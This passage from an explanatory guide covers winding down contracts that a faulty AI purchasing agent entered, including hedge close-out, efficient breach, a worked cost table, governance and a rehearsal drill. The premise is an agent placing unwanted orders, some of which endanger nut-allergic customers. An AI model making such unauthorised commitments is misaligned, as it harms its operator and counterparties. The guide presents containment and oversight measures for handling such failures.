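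If the company defaults on a hedge, the other party, usually a bank, can claim the cost of replacing the trade. For a fixed-price electricity hedge, that cost is how far the market price has fallen below the fixed price, multiplied by the amount of electricity the contract still covers, as in the earlier exit-cost table. If the market price has risen above the fixed price, the bank would normally owe the company the difference, despite the default.

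Under the 2002 ISDA form, the party that did not default makes this calculation. Sidley's *English Court Rules on 2002 ISDA Master Close-Out Provisions* (2018) reports that the English High Court, in a dispute over a currency swap with Lehman Brothers, held that both the method and the result must be objectively reasonable. According to Casemine's summary of *Lehman Brothers Special Financing Inc v. National Power Corporation & Anor*, the court preferred the price of an actual replacement trade to an earlier indicative quotation. An operator that receives a claim should therefore ask whether the bank replaced the trade, and at what price.

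### Is it acceptable to breach and pay?

Taking the 216,000 spare boxes in the packaging order would cost the food company €43,200, as calculated earlier. Refusing them before production and paying the supplier's lost profit of €0.10 a box would cost it €21,600. The supplier earns the same either way, and the food company saves €21,600 because no one makes boxes that cost €0.40 each to produce and resell for €0.30.

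Economists call a breach efficient when it leaves the two parties together better off than performance would. Klass (2014), in *Efficient Breach*, shows that damages can encourage performance as well as breach. In Klass's example, a seller has promised goods for $10 a unit, and the buyer expects to make $2 on each. If the seller's costs rise to $13, it loses $3 a unit by delivering but only $2 by paying damages, so it breaches. If they rise only to $11, it loses $1 by delivering, so it delivers. Both choices are best for the two parties together.

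The argument depends on damages covering the whole loss, and often they don't. Klass points out that lawsuits cost money, judges make mistakes, and a party rarely knows what its breach will cost the other side. The supplier in the packaging example might have to spend €5,000 on lawyers to recover its €21,600. There is also a moral objection. Someone who promises to buy boxes has not promised to either buy them or pay damages, and paying damages does not make it right to break the promise.

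Markovits and Schwartz, in *The Myth of Efficient Breach*, answer that paying damages is consistent with the morality of promising because commercial parties mean their contracts as promises to perform or pay. Shiffrin (2012), in *Must I Mean What You Think I Should Have Said?*, finds this reading unpersuasive. Contracting parties can avoid the dispute by agreeing on a cancellation payment in advance, because a buyer that makes that payment keeps its promise.

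Without such a clause, the operator should first try to buy a release. The food company could offer the supplier €23,000, which is €1,400 more than the supplier's lost profit and probably cheaper for both than a lawsuit. If the supplier refuses a fair offer and has not started work, breach is defensible, provided the operator gives early notice and pays compensation without making the supplier sue. Refusing to pay for goods the operator has already used is much harder to defend, because it saves no resources and only moves money from the supplier to the operator.

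### One lease, 40 orders and a hedge

Suppose a food company finds a fault in its agent on Monday 1 March and halts it. The agent has left three kinds of contract:

- **An office lease** at €3,000 a month, with 24 months to run. The company has no use for the office. It can leave on 31 August if it gives notice by 31 March and pays a penalty of €6,000.
- **40 purchase orders** for €1,000 each. The company can resell unwanted goods for €700.
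- **An electricity hedge** with a bank on 20 MWh a month for 24 months at €80, when the market price is €60. The company's bakeries use only 15 MWh a month.

The lease involves the most money. The company uses the break clause, which costs €24,000, including six months' rent and the penalty. Keeping the lease would cost €72,000, and the landlord wants €30,000 to release the company immediately. Subletting at €2,000 a month would leave a shortfall of €24,000 over the term plus €3,000 in letting fees, and the subtenant might stop paying. Walking out could cost the full €72,000 in England. Where the landlord must try to relet, walking out would cost €15,000 if a new tenant arrived after four months and the letting fees were the same, but more than the break clause if reletting took over seven months.

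The hedge has the most urgent deadline. The bank has asked for €2,000 in security by Tuesday, a payment the agent used to make. If nobody pays and the bank ends the trade, the company will owe €9,600 at once and its bakeries will lose their protection against rising prices. The finance manager pays the €2,000. The company keeps the 15 MWh a month that the bakeries need and ends the other 5 MWh, for €2,400 plus a €200 fee. Keeping the surplus would also cost €2,400 if the price stayed at €60, but €4,800 if it fell to €40, so the company pays the €200 fee to avoid that risk.

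Four of the orders are for almond flour, due on Wednesday at a bakery that makes nut-free bread. Accepting the flour could endanger customers. The suppliers won't release the company from the contracts, so it refuses delivery and pays each supplier €200 for lost profit and €50 for the cost of settling. The table lists every contract by its next deadline.

| Contract | Next deadline | Decision | Cost | Cost of performing |
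|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge, 15 MWh a month | Security due 2 March | Perform | €0 | €0 |
| Hedge, surplus 5 MWh a month | Price changes daily | Terminate under the terms | €2,600 | €2,400 |
| 4 orders of almond flour | Delivery 3 March | Breach and pay | €1,000 | €1,200 |
| 10 orders with a 10% cancellation fee | Shipping 4 March | Terminate under the terms | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| 6 orders with no right to cancel | Production 8 March | Renegotiate, at €150 each | €900 | €1,800 |
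| 8 orders already delivered | Payment 15 March | Pay and resell | €2,400 | €2,400 |
| 12 orders the company needs | Payment 15 March | Perform | €0 | €0 |
| Office lease | Notice by 31 March | Terminate under the terms | €24,000 | €72,000 |
| **Total** | | | **€31,900** | **€82,800** |

The row for the 15 MWh hedge shows no cost because the company wanted that protection, although it is currently paying more than the market price. Neither total includes staff time or the company's own legal fees.

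The lease makes up three quarters of the final cost, and missing its notice date would add €48,000. The 40 orders will take most of the staff's time but could not cost nearly as much. Somebody should send the lease notice in the first week and get a receipt, rather than after the orders are finished.

### Who runs the wind-down

One named manager should run the wind-down, with power to halt the agent, spend money and sign releases. The team should include a lawyer, an engineer and someone from finance, each with a deputy. The person who built or championed the agent should advise but not lead, because they may be slow to accept that it has failed. The Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to write down in advance who takes which decisions and when.

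The manager also needs permission to start the wind-down before anyone has proved the fault is real. According to PKF Littlejohn's *Wind-down planning*, a review of financial firms' wind-down plans by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that firms often decided too late, when they were already under stress. An operator can set a simple trigger, such as three orders in a week that staff would not have placed.

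The corrected agent may be useful for finding the contracts, which requires reading thousands of messages. It can start searching a copy of the records immediately if it has no means of sending anything. A different model is better for this job, because the original may overlook the same promises again. Staff should still check a sample by hand.

The agent should not write to counterparties or sign anything until engineers know what caused the fault. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent is often not enough. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, restoring the agent's own state would have fixed the problem in only 35. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Engineers should therefore replay the situations that led to the bad contracts, with no real suppliers connected, and see what the agent does. If it acts correctly,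 it can draft letters for a person to send. It can sign again after the manager has closed or assigned every affected contract, starting with a new mandate that allows only small, short commitments.

### A rehearsal before deployment

An operator can test all this before its agent signs a real contract. Colleagues play the counterparties and make 20 test contracts with the agent, along with a few open offers. Some should be easy to miss, such as an acceptance in a chat message, a subscription that renews itself, and a guarantee. One should require a payment the next morning. The organiser then declares a fault on an ordinary working day, without warning the team, and times the response.

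| Measure | How to take it | Reasonable first target |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a full list | From the alarm until the list contains all 20 contracts and every open offer | The start of the next working day |
| Share of contracts with a known exit date | Contracts with the correct exit date and notice deadline, divided by all 20 | 95%, and every contract that costs over €1,000 to leave |
| Time to notify every counterparty | From the alarm until the last one confirms receipt | 24 hours |

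The first target is close to what American regulators demand of troubled banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), such a bank must be able to hand over records of its derivatives and similar contracts by 7 a.m., with at least eight hours' notice, using the previous day's closing values. A small company with a good register has far fewer contracts to list.

The first attempt to list the live contracts will probably contain errors. Nearly 1,000 financial firms took part in a 2024 trial of the EU's register of technology contracts, and only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks (European Banking Authority, 2024). Half of the others failed fewer than five checks, so many of the errors were probably quick to fix.

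The organiser should also check whether anyone made the payment due the next morning, and whether the agent could still send a message after step 3. The team should repeat the rehearsal whenever the operator gives the agent a new type of contract to sign. The results also show which ways out of a contract the operator can use in practice. If the team needs three days to produce the list, it could miss a two-day cancellation period, so the operator should negotiate a longer one or not let the agent sign such contracts.
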